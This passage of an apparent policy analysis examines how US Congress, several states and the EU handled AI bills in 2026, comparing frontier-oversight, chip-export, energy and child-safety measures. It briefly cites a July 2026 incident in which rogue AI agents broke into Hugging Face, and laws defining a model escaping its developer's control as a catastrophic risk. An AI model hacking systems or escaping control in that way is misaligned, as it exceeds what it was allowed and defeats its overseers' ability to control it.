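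September is the hardest month to interpret because so much happened at once. Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bipartisan safety bill. LaCasse reports that, according to people who knew about the talks, Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had largely motivated the bill. A researcher's warning about extinction is highly intangible evidence, so its reported influence counts against the idea that legislators respond only to harm they can see. They may have taken Coxon more seriously because agents had just broken into Hugging Face, but the available accounts don't establish whether they did. OpenAI was also urging Congress to pass mandatory safety rules, and on 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development.

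The content of the bills is better evidence than their timing that the incidents mattered. Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill on AI agents in late June, shortly before the breach. It was mainly about consumers, and would create a federal registry of trusted agents and require shopping assistants to act in the user's interest, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. By September, Sabin was listing it among attempts to make agents more secure and transparent. Bills that would allow developers to be prosecuted for their agents' hacking, or require a list of every agent on a network, came after the breach. Congress was likely to debate AI in the autumn of 2026 anyway, but the incidents probably helped to make rogue agents part of that debate.

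### Measuring attention before and after July

A crude count of proposals points the same way. In the twelve weeks before Hugging Face's announcement, members of Congress put forward at least two federal proposals on frontier models or AI agents, the FRONTIER Act and Warner's draft. In the next twelve weeks they put forward at least five: the AI Kill Switch Act, the Stop Rogue AI Act, the Sanders–Casar ban, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the draft CLAIM Act. The count is more likely to miss earlier bills, because journalists look harder for AI bills after a scandal. The increase may also reflect Coxon's warning and the last weeks of campaigning before the House left Washington, both of which fell in the later period.

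Hearings would be a better measure because committees have limited time for them, but counting them is not enough. Suppose committees held ten AI hearings in the first half of the year and thirty in the second, and loss of control came up in two and then six. Both counts would have tripled, so the share would still be one in five, and we would have no sign that the breach had moved loss of control ahead of other AI issues. Chatbots or copyright would make a useful comparison, since the breach had little to do with either. If attention to loss of control jumped in late July while attention to those subjects stayed level, the breach would be the most likely reason.

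News coverage also needs to be tracked by date. A rise that began on 16 July would point to the breach, while one that began in the second week of September would fit Coxon's warning better. Weekly counts would be much more useful than monthly ones because so many events fell close together.

Polls can help measure change only if they repeat an earlier question. Large majorities already wanted slower AI in 2023, so a high figure in September 2026 is little evidence that the events of July changed opinion. A better baseline is the spring survey in which few senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be a top issue for voters. If the same question produced a much higher figure now, we would still have to separate the effect of the breach from that of the campaign against data centres.

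### How far the issue got

*Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that members of both parties were showing more willingness to regulate AI by mid-September, but that a law was unlikely to come quickly. The ten House members said that committees had already approved dozens of bipartisan AI bills. If so, the leaders who control the chamber's time were a bigger obstacle than the committees. Speaker Mike Johnson cancelled the last day of votes before the midterms, so the House left a day early.

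Opponents first said little, then denied the problem, and then made what may have been a symbolic concession, much as Cobb and Ross would predict. In August, the Trump administration said very little in public about the rogue agents. On 14 September, President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax". Two weeks later, he and the heads of several AI companies signed the voluntary accord, which he described as "morally binding". Blumenthal objected that companies could stop being "morally bound". The accord may also be a sincere attempt to reduce the danger.

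The hearing on 30 September did give the subject some official time, though Hawley held it in an unlikely place, his subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend, and the company said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday. The senators finished without agreeing on what to do next, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

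The incidents helped to produce new bills and at least one hearing. The hearing is some evidence of serious consideration, but the subcommittee that held it has little power over technology policy, so it gives AI safety only a weak place on the formal agenda. The new caucus can brief members and promote bills, but it can't approve them or compel a company to testify. Some House Democrats want a select committee on AI, which LaCasse reports would have subpoena power, but existing committees may resist it.

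## How AI bills of different types have fared in Congress

Four senators introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which covers energy permits and data centre costs, on 30 September 2026. President Trump signed it nine weeks later, on 3 December. By then neither chamber had voted on the bills on rogue agents or on any of the main bills on frontier oversight. BAAJA's passage suggests that tangible issues fare better in Congress, but the same Senate had blocked a simpler bill on who pays for data centres' electricity, even though only three House members had opposed it.

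### How far each bill got

The table gives the furthest stage each bill had reached by 4 December 2026. It includes two failures from earlier years because the successes are hard to interpret without them.

| Type of issue | Bill | Main requirement | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangible economic | BAAJA | Faster energy permits; data centres pay their grid costs | Law, December 2026 |
| Tangible economic | Ratepayer Protection Act | State regulators consider making data centres pay for grid upgrades | Passed the House 417 to 3; blocked in the Senate |
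| Strategic | GAIN AI Act | American buyers get first call on AI chips | Dropped from the 2025 defence bill |
| Strategic | AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts | Limits on sales of chips and chipmaking tools to China; tracking of chips | Reportedly cleared for the 2026 defence bill |
| Identifiable victims | TAKE IT DOWN Act | Platforms remove intimate images that the subject did not agree to share | Law, May 2025 |
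| Identifiable victims | Kids Online Safety Act | Platforms take care to prevent certain harms to children | Passed the Senate 91 to 3 in 2024; no House vote |
| Frontier oversight | AI Risk Evaluation Act | Government testing before release | Introduced, September 2025 |
| Frontier oversight | FRONTIER Act | Published safety plans, audits, incident reports | Introduced, July 2026; sponsors disagree over a rewrite |
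| Frontier oversight | AI Kill Switch Act | Developers stay able to shut systems down | Introduced, July 2026 |
| Frontier oversight | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No release of superintelligence; a pause on advanced AI | Introduced in both chambers, September 2026 |

Every type except frontier oversight includes a bill that succeeded, or is close to succeeding, and another that failed. So issue type alone can't be enough to get a bill passed, though it may help.

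### Who pays for the grid

BAAJA requires the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates power lines between states, to change how it prices transmission. Data centres will pay for their share of the existing grid and the extra cost of serving them, according to Contractor's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill*. Utilities must also get financial guarantees before they build for a new data centre and be able to recover their costs if it leaves, according to Sheppard's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026). Without such a rule, households could end up paying for most of a $100 million substation if the customer it was built for closed after three years.

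These provisions are a small part of a bill of more than 400 pages that is mostly about speeding up permits. Labour unions, clean energy companies and fossil fuel groups all supported it, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*, and its authors had spent years negotiating. Data centre developers also gain from it because it would speed up the power plants they need. When Oregon's two Democratic senators asked for a vote on banning data centres from public land, Republicans blocked it, according to KSL's *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews*.

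The Ratepayer Protection Act was nearly all about electricity costs. It would have told state regulators to consider making data centres above 100 megawatts pay the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. The House passed it 417 to 3, but Senate Democrats blocked it on a vote of 57 to 43, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). BAAJA passed the House by only 249 to 176, yet it became law. Voters' anger about electricity bills probably helped BAAJA, but it wasn't enough on its own to get the Ratepayer Protection Act through Congress.

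### Chips, before and after a scandal

In 2025, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to put the GAIN AI Act in the annual defence bill. Nvidia lobbied against the act with White House support, and negotiators took it out, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China*. A year later, three chip bills had got through the same negotiations. House and Senate leaders had approved them, and Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last consent needed on 3 December. Congress still had to pass the defence bill. This account comes from people who spoke anonymously about private talks.

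The strategic case for limits hardly changed between the two attempts, but the opponent did. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that supporters of tighter controls had been losing for two years and won only when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, became the best illustration of their case. The bills were already ready when the scandal broke, as Kingdon's theory would predict. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 in January, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

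The final limits may be milder than the rhetoric suggests. Lau and colleagues describe a November text that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, while Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months. Negotiators also softened the MATCH Act, so companies will need permission to service restricted chipmaking tools in China instead of being banned from doing so.

### Images of real people, and children online

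The TAKE IT DOWN Act passed the Senate by unanimous consent and the House by 409 to 2. It requires platforms to remove an intimate image, real or AI-made, within 48 hours of a complaint from the person in it. Teenage victims had told their stories to Congress, the First Lady campaigned for the bill, and several large technology companies supported it.

Like the Take It Down Act, the Kids Online Safety Act, which is mainly about social media, had identifiable victims. Parents of children who had died brought photographs to the Capitol, 91 senators voted for the bill, and President Biden supported it. Trade groups for the big platforms opposed it, and House leaders worried about free speech and never held a vote. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove a picture after a complaint, which is a narrow and inexpensive duty, whereas the Kids Online Safety Act's general duty to prevent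 harm could affect almost every part of a platform's design. Sympathetic victims helped both bills but did not determine how much legislators were willing to demand of companies.

### Four approaches to frontier oversight

The AI Risk Evaluation Act, Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill from September 2025, is the oldest of the four frontier bills. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, developers would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and could not release an advanced system until they had complied. The department could ask for the system's code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The bill's list of "adverse AI incidents" ranges from loss of control to damage to labour markets, so it covers tangible harms as well as catastrophic ones, but the bill has not moved past its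 early stages.

The FRONTIER Act has the most developed text. Its sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a discussion draft in early June 2026 and introduced the bill on 23 July. Crowell & Moring give June as the date of introduction, which fits only the draft. The difference matters for judging the effect of that summer's AI incidents, because the sponsors introduced the bill a week after Hugging Face announced its break-in but had worked out the basic idea beforehand.

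The FRONTIER Act would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). A supercomputer doing a billion billion operations a second would need about three years to do that many. Large developers would have to publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks, protecting a model's weights and deciding whether to release it. The largest would also have to hire auditors licensed by the Commerce Department. The bill had five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*) and 11 by November, according to Crowell & Moring.

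On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a tougher version. Kasanmascheff reports that it would apply continuous independent assessment to developers that had spent at least $5 billion on AI in the previous three years. Assessors would work on site, with access to internal models and staff. Developers would choose their own assessors at first, but the Commerce Department would take over the choice once there were enough assessors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, and Lau and colleagues cite a report that Trahan might go ahead without him.

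The other two bills, the AI Kill Switch Act and the Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence, set out less procedure. Representative Ro Khanna, who supports the ban, is planning his own bill with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised systems. So in 2027 advocates of frontier oversight will have several quite different bills competing for one place on the schedule.

### The president's support

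Trump's position predicts the outcomes about as well as the type of issue does. He campaigned for BAAJA and signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, but he has not supported any frontier bill. His administration has also opposed state bills. In February 2026, the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Doug Fiefia's frontier bill and called the bill "unfixable". The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent but then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

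The chip bills would mostly make Trump's stated position permanent, even though he had allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China. He has often said that China should not get the more advanced Blackwell chips, and Eastland says the AI OVERWATCH Act would apply at the Blackwell level. Measures in the defence bill are also harder to veto, because vetoing the bill holds up military policy. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggests that Trump "may have no choice but to bargain". He vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him within ten days.

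An ordinary frontier bill would have no such protection. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Going by the margins in Lau and colleagues, Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, so they would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

The White House's March 2026 legislative framework offers another test of the president's influence. It listed electricity costs, but not chip exports, as a subject for Congress, yet bills on both advanced far. The Ratepayer Protection Act failed even though its subject was on the list. The framework is a better guide to what the president would sign than to what Congress will pass. On frontier models, it mainly argued against heavy regulation, calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

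No president has yet had to veto a frontier AI bill. Congressional leaders may not have advanced these bills because they expected a veto, agreed with the president, or had other priorities. Outside observers couldn't tell these reasons apart, since each would lead to the same inaction.

### Sixty votes in the Senate

In the Senate, a minority can hold up most bills by refusing to end debate, a tactic called the filibuster. Ending debate takes 60 votes. The Ratepayer Protection Act got 57, a majority but three too few. BAAJA got 73 at the same stage and 62 on final passage.

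The frontier bills stalled in 2026 before they got far enough for this rule to apply, but it will matter more in 2027. A Democratic majority of 56 would need four Republican votes to pass a frontier bill, which seems possible, given that Hawley has already sponsored two such bills. Overriding a veto would be harder because it would take another seven votes.

The timing of the session may also have held back frontier bills. A party about to lose its majority wants to settle matters quickly, while the party about to gain one has reason to wait. Several Democrats voted against BAAJA because they expected better terms in January. Trahan can likewise offer the next House a stronger bill than this one would accept. Some of the gap between BAAJA and the FRONTIER Act in December 2026 may therefore reflect who wanted a vote before January.

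### Companies, committees and untested methods

The chip bills offer the best evidence that lobbying affects how AI bills fare. Banks told Huang at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat the GAIN AI Act. When Nvidia lost its standing in Washington, similar measures advanced. But the scandal also drew enormous attention to chip sales, so we can't tell how much of the change came from weaker lobbying rather than greater interest.

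Some big AI developers support frontier oversight, but they want different versions of it. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed mandatory government evaluation before release. According to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the evaluator could not stop a release under this plan, and a company could go ahead if the evaluation ran late. Anthropic's plan, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed evaluation.

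BAAJA gave technology companies faster access to electricity in return for paying their share, so it doesn't show that the companies can be beaten on a tangible issue.

Committee jurisdiction was an obstacle for the chip bills, since one chairman could have stopped measures that the leaders of both chambers had approved. It hardly slowed BAAJA. Popular Information's *Fossil fuels get guarantees. Renewables get promises* reports that the Senate advanced the bill without any public hearings, two days after the release of a rewritten 494-page text. Leaders can bypass committees when they want a bill. The FRONTIER Act has to go through both the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee, but four of its original sponsors sit on Energy and Commerce. For 2027, Senator John Hickenlooper has proposed a select committee to coordinate the Senate's AI work, and Senator Chris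 Van Hollen has proposed a joint panel of both chambers, but some incoming committee leaders object.

Frontier oversight is also a newer subject for Congress than energy permitting, even though the AI Risk Evaluation Act is a year older than BAAJA. Congress has argued about energy permits for decades and knows how to regulate a power line, but there is no agreed method for measuring loss of control or an AI system's ability to improve itself. Khan points out that OpenAI's plan would have the government develop such methods later, together with the companies it is supposed to measure. She compares this with an easier field, cybersecurity, where Congress passed a law on reporting attacks against critical infrastructure in 2022. Four years later, there is still no settled definition of an attack serious enough to report.

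Novelty is a good reason for legislators to hesitate over strict testing requirements, but not to reject the whole AI safety agenda. Developers already publish safety plans and reports on their models, so Congress could require those almost immediately.

### The preemption dispute

Preemption has caused more trouble for frontier oversight bills than for the other types. Exports are already a federal matter, and BAAJA leaves states some say over how data centres connect to the grid. A few states already regulate what the FRONTIER Act covers, so the bill has to specify what happens to their laws.

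A federal law can set a ceiling or a floor for state rules. Suppose Congress gave developers 30 days to report a safety incident and a state gave them 15, as Fiefia's Utah bill would have done. A ceiling would override the state's deadline, so developers would have 30 days everywhere, while a floor would leave them with 15 days in that state and 30 in most other places.

The fight over preempting state AI laws began before any of the 2026 bills. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. Trump issued an order against them in December, and the March framework called for a single national standard from Congress. The June draft of what became the FRONTIER Act proposed three years of preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the plan did too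 little about "dangers of advanced AI", and 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to oppose the preemption.

The bill as introduced would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trahan's November outline would instead make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed.

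A federal AI law loses some supporters whether it sets a minimum standard that states can exceed or bars stricter state laws. A uniform rule is the main thing it can offer companies that already face state laws. With only a minimum standard, those companies would take on federal duties and still have to follow stricter state laws. CCIA, a technology trade group, estimates that preempting state laws would bring the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, nearly all of it extra tax revenue from faster use of AI, though this rests on the group's own assumptions. But barring stricter state laws could leave safety advocates worse off than having no federal law at all. Khan describes how Congress could switch off state laws at once, while the federal standards and auditors meant to replace them take years to develop.

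The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, favours broad federal preemption of state AI laws but would accept a narrow version covering only the development of AI models. It credits Anthropic with a version in which federal law would displace state rules only on matters the federal bill regulates. In *Congress needs an AI framework now*, Knapp (2026) would leave preemption out of the bill. He works for the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safety laws, and fears that an argument about federalism will block provisions on audits and incident reports that members of both parties could support.

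I doubt that the two can be separated so easily, since preemption might be what persuades reluctant Republicans and companies to support a frontier bill. A compromise could delay preemption, for example by keeping state laws in force until the Commerce Department had licensed enough auditors and written its standards. This would remove the gap that Khan describes and still eventually give companies one set of rules.

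### What the White House accord does to legislation

The voluntary accord that Trump and six technology chiefs signed in September 2026 could take the place of a law. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, and a senator who would rather not vote on frontier oversight can now say that the companies have promised to deal with it. Senator Elizabeth Warren argues that the conduct of Huang, one of the signatories, shows why such promises are not enough.

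The accord could also prepare for a law. The Associated Press reports that it left room for future regulation. The FRONTIER Act would depend on auditors who know how to examine frontier models, and there are very few of them. If the companies hire outside auditors now, as the accord envisages, those auditors will gain experience and develop methods that Congress could later make compulsory. The danger is that the companies would be choosing and paying the auditors who set the norms for audits, and a later law might simply copy those norms.

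So far the accord has not stopped people from drafting bills. Trahan published her tougher outline about seven weeks after the signing, and several other proposals circulated in Congress in November. The accord's effect on legislation will be easier to judge when a signatory misses a commitment or an auditor reports something alarming. If Congress learns of it and holds a hearing, the accord will have given advocates new evidence, but it will have worked more like a substitute for legislation if the reports stay private.

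### Prospects for 2027

Nat Purser, who directs US policy at an institute that supports mandatory audits, sees "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress". She told the Associated Press that the public is more engaged than a year ago and that new state laws put pressure on Congress. Phil Aroneanu, whose group Irreplaceable wants to halt frontier development, expects resistance to regulation to "break dramatically". Jones and Baumgartner's theory allows for such a sudden change, but Purser and Aroneanu both have a professional interest in being optimistic.

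Others expect little from Congress. Cato argues that the veto will stop any heavy regulation, an outcome it welcomes, and that only narrow bills can become law. It suggests clarifying when companies are liable for harm done by their AI agents, and creating a national database of data centres' energy and water use. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks Democrats might do well to fit their proposals to the March framework, but adds that they may then struggle to convince voters that the result deals with all their concerns. Frontier safety would be the hardest part to fit, since the framework doesn't mention catastrophic risk.

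Cato also warns that officials could use the power to suspend a model to punish a company, a concern that could divide supporters of oversight. Trump's officials would hold that power for the next two years, and they have already made Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks. Cato wants a judge to approve any shutdown and the law to define catastrophic risk in numbers. It points to a draft by Anthropic that sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Democrats who support emergency powers in principle may want similar limits, at least until 2029.

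Requirements to report incidents and publish safety plans therefore seem more likely to become law in the next two years than a power to halt development. These requirements cost little, cover some work that developers already do, and give the president's officials less power over any one company. They could also be added to the next defence bill, as the chip limits were, if congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs agreed. A standalone bill with the same text would probably need either Trump's signature or about a dozen more Republican senators than have shown much interest so far.

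## Where frontier oversight became law: US states and the European Union

Congress had not voted on any of the main frontier oversight bills by early December 2026, but three US states and the European Union already had such laws. These laws are hard to explain if intangible issues usually lose, because hardly anyone had experienced an AI catastrophe when legislators passed them. However, most of them require much less of developers than their sponsors first proposed, and few voters are likely to have noticed them.

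The table compares five American bills with the European rules. The last column is a rough judgement based on who took part in each and how widely the press covered it.

| Measure | Who put it on the agenda | Sponsors' frame | What got cut | Main opponents | Visibility to voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | A state senator and three advocacy groups | Preventing catastrophes | A new state regulator, then the whole bill | Most of the tech industry, some Democrats in Congress | Medium |
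| SB 53, California (2025) | The same senator and the governor's expert group | Safety together with innovation | Liability for harm, the duty to be able to shut a model down | Some large technology companies | Low |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025) | Two state legislators | Bioweapons and automated crime | The ban on releasing unsafe models | Tech lobbyists, an industry super PAC | Low |
| SB 315, Illinois (2026) | Two state legislators and a safety group | Harms that have already begun | Nothing major reported | A tech trade group | Low |
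| SB 813, California (2026) | A state senator and a group that promotes independent audits | Independent checks on companies | A standards commission | Tech trade associations | Low |
| General-purpose model rules, EU (2024) | National governments and the European Parliament | Product safety and "systemic risk" | Heavy duties for most models | France, Germany, Italy and some AI companies | Low to medium |

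### Two attempts in California

Scott Wiener, then a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to send safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to switch off models under their control. The attorney general could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety. Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the bill applied to models costing more than $100 million to train and that the tech industry lobbied intensely against it.

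An early version of California's SB 1047 would have created a state department called the Frontier Model Division. Legislators replaced it with a board before a committee vote, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Both chambers then passed the bill, which aimed to prevent disasters that had never happened.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024), he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He argued that regulating only the largest models could give people a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Prominent Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, had also been nervous about the bill, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*.

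Newsom announced a group of experts in the same message. In June 2025 they recommended transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, and Wiener built SB 53 around those ideas. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who disclose dangers. The framing had also changed, and the title of the official announcement, the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), doesn't mention danger. Some large companies still spent millions on a last attempt to stop the bill, according to GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill*, though Anthropic endorsed it.

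Newsom signed SB 53 exactly one year after he vetoed SB 1047. The two bills had the same author and addressed much the same danger, so issue type can't explain why he vetoed one and signed the other. The most obvious difference is that SB 53 required companies to describe their precautions and did not make them liable for a catastrophe. Newsom had also helped shape SB 53, and by 2025 he could criticise a Republican president for doing too little about AI.

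### New York and Illinois borrow the text

In New York, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores presented their RAISE Act as protection against dangers such as AI-assisted bioweapons and automated crime (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, 2025). Both chambers passed it on 12 June 2025, but it reached Governor Kathy Hochul only in December (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, 2025). She replaced its text with something very close to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Lobbyists had argued that state laws should be uniform so that companies knew what to expect, Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported.

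The sponsors won back parts of their bill. Developers must report a serious safety incident, or one they reasonably believe has happened, within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. New York also gets a new AI oversight office. But the sponsors lost the rule that would have stopped companies from releasing unsafe models, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The final law also replaces their threshold based on computing costs with one based on revenue, which could miss a company that has raised billions from investors but sells very little.

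Legislators wrote these changes into law early the next year, and the state Senate approved them 58 to 1, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The vote came after the most contentious parts had been removed.

Illinois went further than either state by requiring an independent audit every year under its law, SB 315. Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, both Democrats, sponsored the bill, and the advocacy group Secure AI helped shape it (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Didech argued that the harms were not theoretical, citing an attack on a water utility and a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired. TechNet, a trade group, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. It passed the House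 unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the Illinois law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model escaping its developer's control, the most intangible danger in this debate. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July, ten days before Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into, so that summer's best-known incident had nothing to do with the law's passage.

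A bill is easier to pass when it borrows from laws in other states. An Illinois legislator could point to two states that had already adopted most of the text, and large developers already had to comply with California's version. It also helped that Democrats held the governorship and both chambers in all three states. Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states hold about 20% of the US population but account for roughly 40% of its AI market. By choosing friendly legislatures in a few large states, advocates could get something like a national standard without winning over Congress, at least until a federal law preempts the state laws.

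### Auditors whom nobody has to hire

California's SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, concerns who may check an AI company's work. Fathom, a group that promotes independent assessment of AI, sponsored the bill with support from AI safety groups, while tech trade associations opposed it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The June text would have set up a seven-person commission, including worker, industry and academic members, to write standards for auditors. The final law leaves that task to a state agency, and its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework" in a release from his office.

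Auditors can apply for the state's endorsement, but no developer has to hire one. A company that hires one may benefit in court, because an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from its model, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register with the state and sets rules on their independence. Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said that industry could not "simply grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. This framing makes sense even without a catastrophe.

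The day after he signed SB 813, Newsom signed a law requiring independent audits of how well companion chatbots protect children, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The same legislature and governor thus made audits compulsory for the more familiar danger and optional for the less familiar one, which is some of the best evidence that tangible stakes strengthen a law. The comparison isn't perfect, since checking how a chatbot treats children is probably easier than assessing whether a model could escape control. Moreover, Illinois required frontier audits without much public interest.

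Nine days after signing SB 813, Newsom ordered officials to move faster and to consult experts on stronger measures. These included auditors inside frontier companies, a kill switch that the government could verify, and mandatory reports when developers lose control of a model. By then the summer's incidents were widely known. In this case, they seem to have affected what the governor was willing to consider more than whether the subject reached him.

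### A late addition to the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. It regulated AI by use, with strict duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. This left a gap for models with many possible uses, and campaigners such as the Future of Life Institute pressed lawmakers to fill it. Slovenia and then France added general-purpose AI to the draft while chairing meetings of the national governments. The governments agreed on a version in December 2022, days after ChatGPT launched, so most of the negotiation took place before the public had any reason to follow it.

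ChatGPT then made the subject far more visible. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed tougher duties on testing, data and energy use for the developers of all "foundation models". That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules with codes of conduct. France and Germany had young AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, that they hoped would compete with American ones. The final agreement set fairly light duties for most general-purpose models, mainly documentation and respect for copyright. It required risk assessment, testing and incident reporting only for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when a model's training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

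The EU could add frontier oversight to the AI Act, a bill it was already going to pass, so the issue didn't need its own place on the agenda. The public probably associated the Act more with facial recognition, which parliamentarians argued about at length. Independent experts later drafted a code of practice that filled in the details of the new rules, with comments from nearly a thousand participants. Most large developers signed it in 2025, though Meta refused.

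The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) notes that the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which concern more familiar harms such as unfair hiring, have been postponed until December 2027. The rules on less tangible harms therefore took effect more than two years before those on more tangible harms are due to. A large part of the reason is probably that only a few companies build the largest models, while the high-risk rules affect thousands of businesses that had asked for more time.

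### Quiet politics

Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) offers an explanation for laws that pass with so little public involvement. Culpepper studied hostile takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that managers usually got the rules they wanted. Few voters cared about takeovers, so politicians had little to gain from learning about them and relied on managers' expertise. Managers could influence the rules through lobbying, expert working groups and the business press. On a subject that angers voters, such as executive pay, politicians can win votes by standing up to business, and managers' expertise matters less.

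Frontier oversight fits this description fairly well. It is technical, few voters name AI as their main concern, and small groups have written most of the text. Newsom's experts supplied the outline of SB 53, and Hochul's office used the Californian law to rewrite New York's. SB 1047 drew the most public debate of the American bills, but mainly from companies, researchers, politicians and some Hollywood actors, and fear of voters did not stop Newsom from vetoing it.

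Culpepper's theory predicts industry will do well in these conditions, and in many ways it did. American developers avoided general liability for catastrophes, a ban on releasing unsafe models, and any state regulator with power to approve releases in advance. The laws mostly require them to publish and follow plans they write themselves.

But quiet politics also helps safety advocates, who, like industry, have expertise to offer. Groups such as Secure AI and Fathom can be useful without mobilising millions of people, because they can explain a model evaluation to a legislator who has never heard of one. On an issue that drew more public attention, groups of this size might never have got a meeting.

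AI companies are also less united than the managers Culpepper describes, who all had reason to fear a takeover. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wrote that Illinois "faced a fierce tech lobby", but that Anthropic and OpenAI were not part of it. Once two of the biggest developers had accepted annual audits, legislators had less reason to believe a trade group that called such audits unworkable.

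Developers may endorse a law because they think it is right, because they already do most of what it requires, or because it could prevent a stricter one. They also prefer one national set of rules to different rules in each state. An OpenAI representative told Illinois senators that aligned state laws could "help create a de facto national direction of travel". Anthropic has come to support stricter regulation. In 2024 it argued that third-party testing needed more experimentation, and by June 2026 its chief executive wanted the government to be able to block the release of models that failed safety tests. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would have had little reason to support that power.

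Later laws have become stricter, with New York shortening the deadline for reports and Illinois adding audits, which suggests that industry does not completely control them. Quiet politics has helped safety advocates get laws passed while leaving industry with a great deal of influence over what those laws require. This is a better result than advocates have had in Congress, but it depends on the subject staying fairly uncontroversial.

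### When AI becomes a party issue

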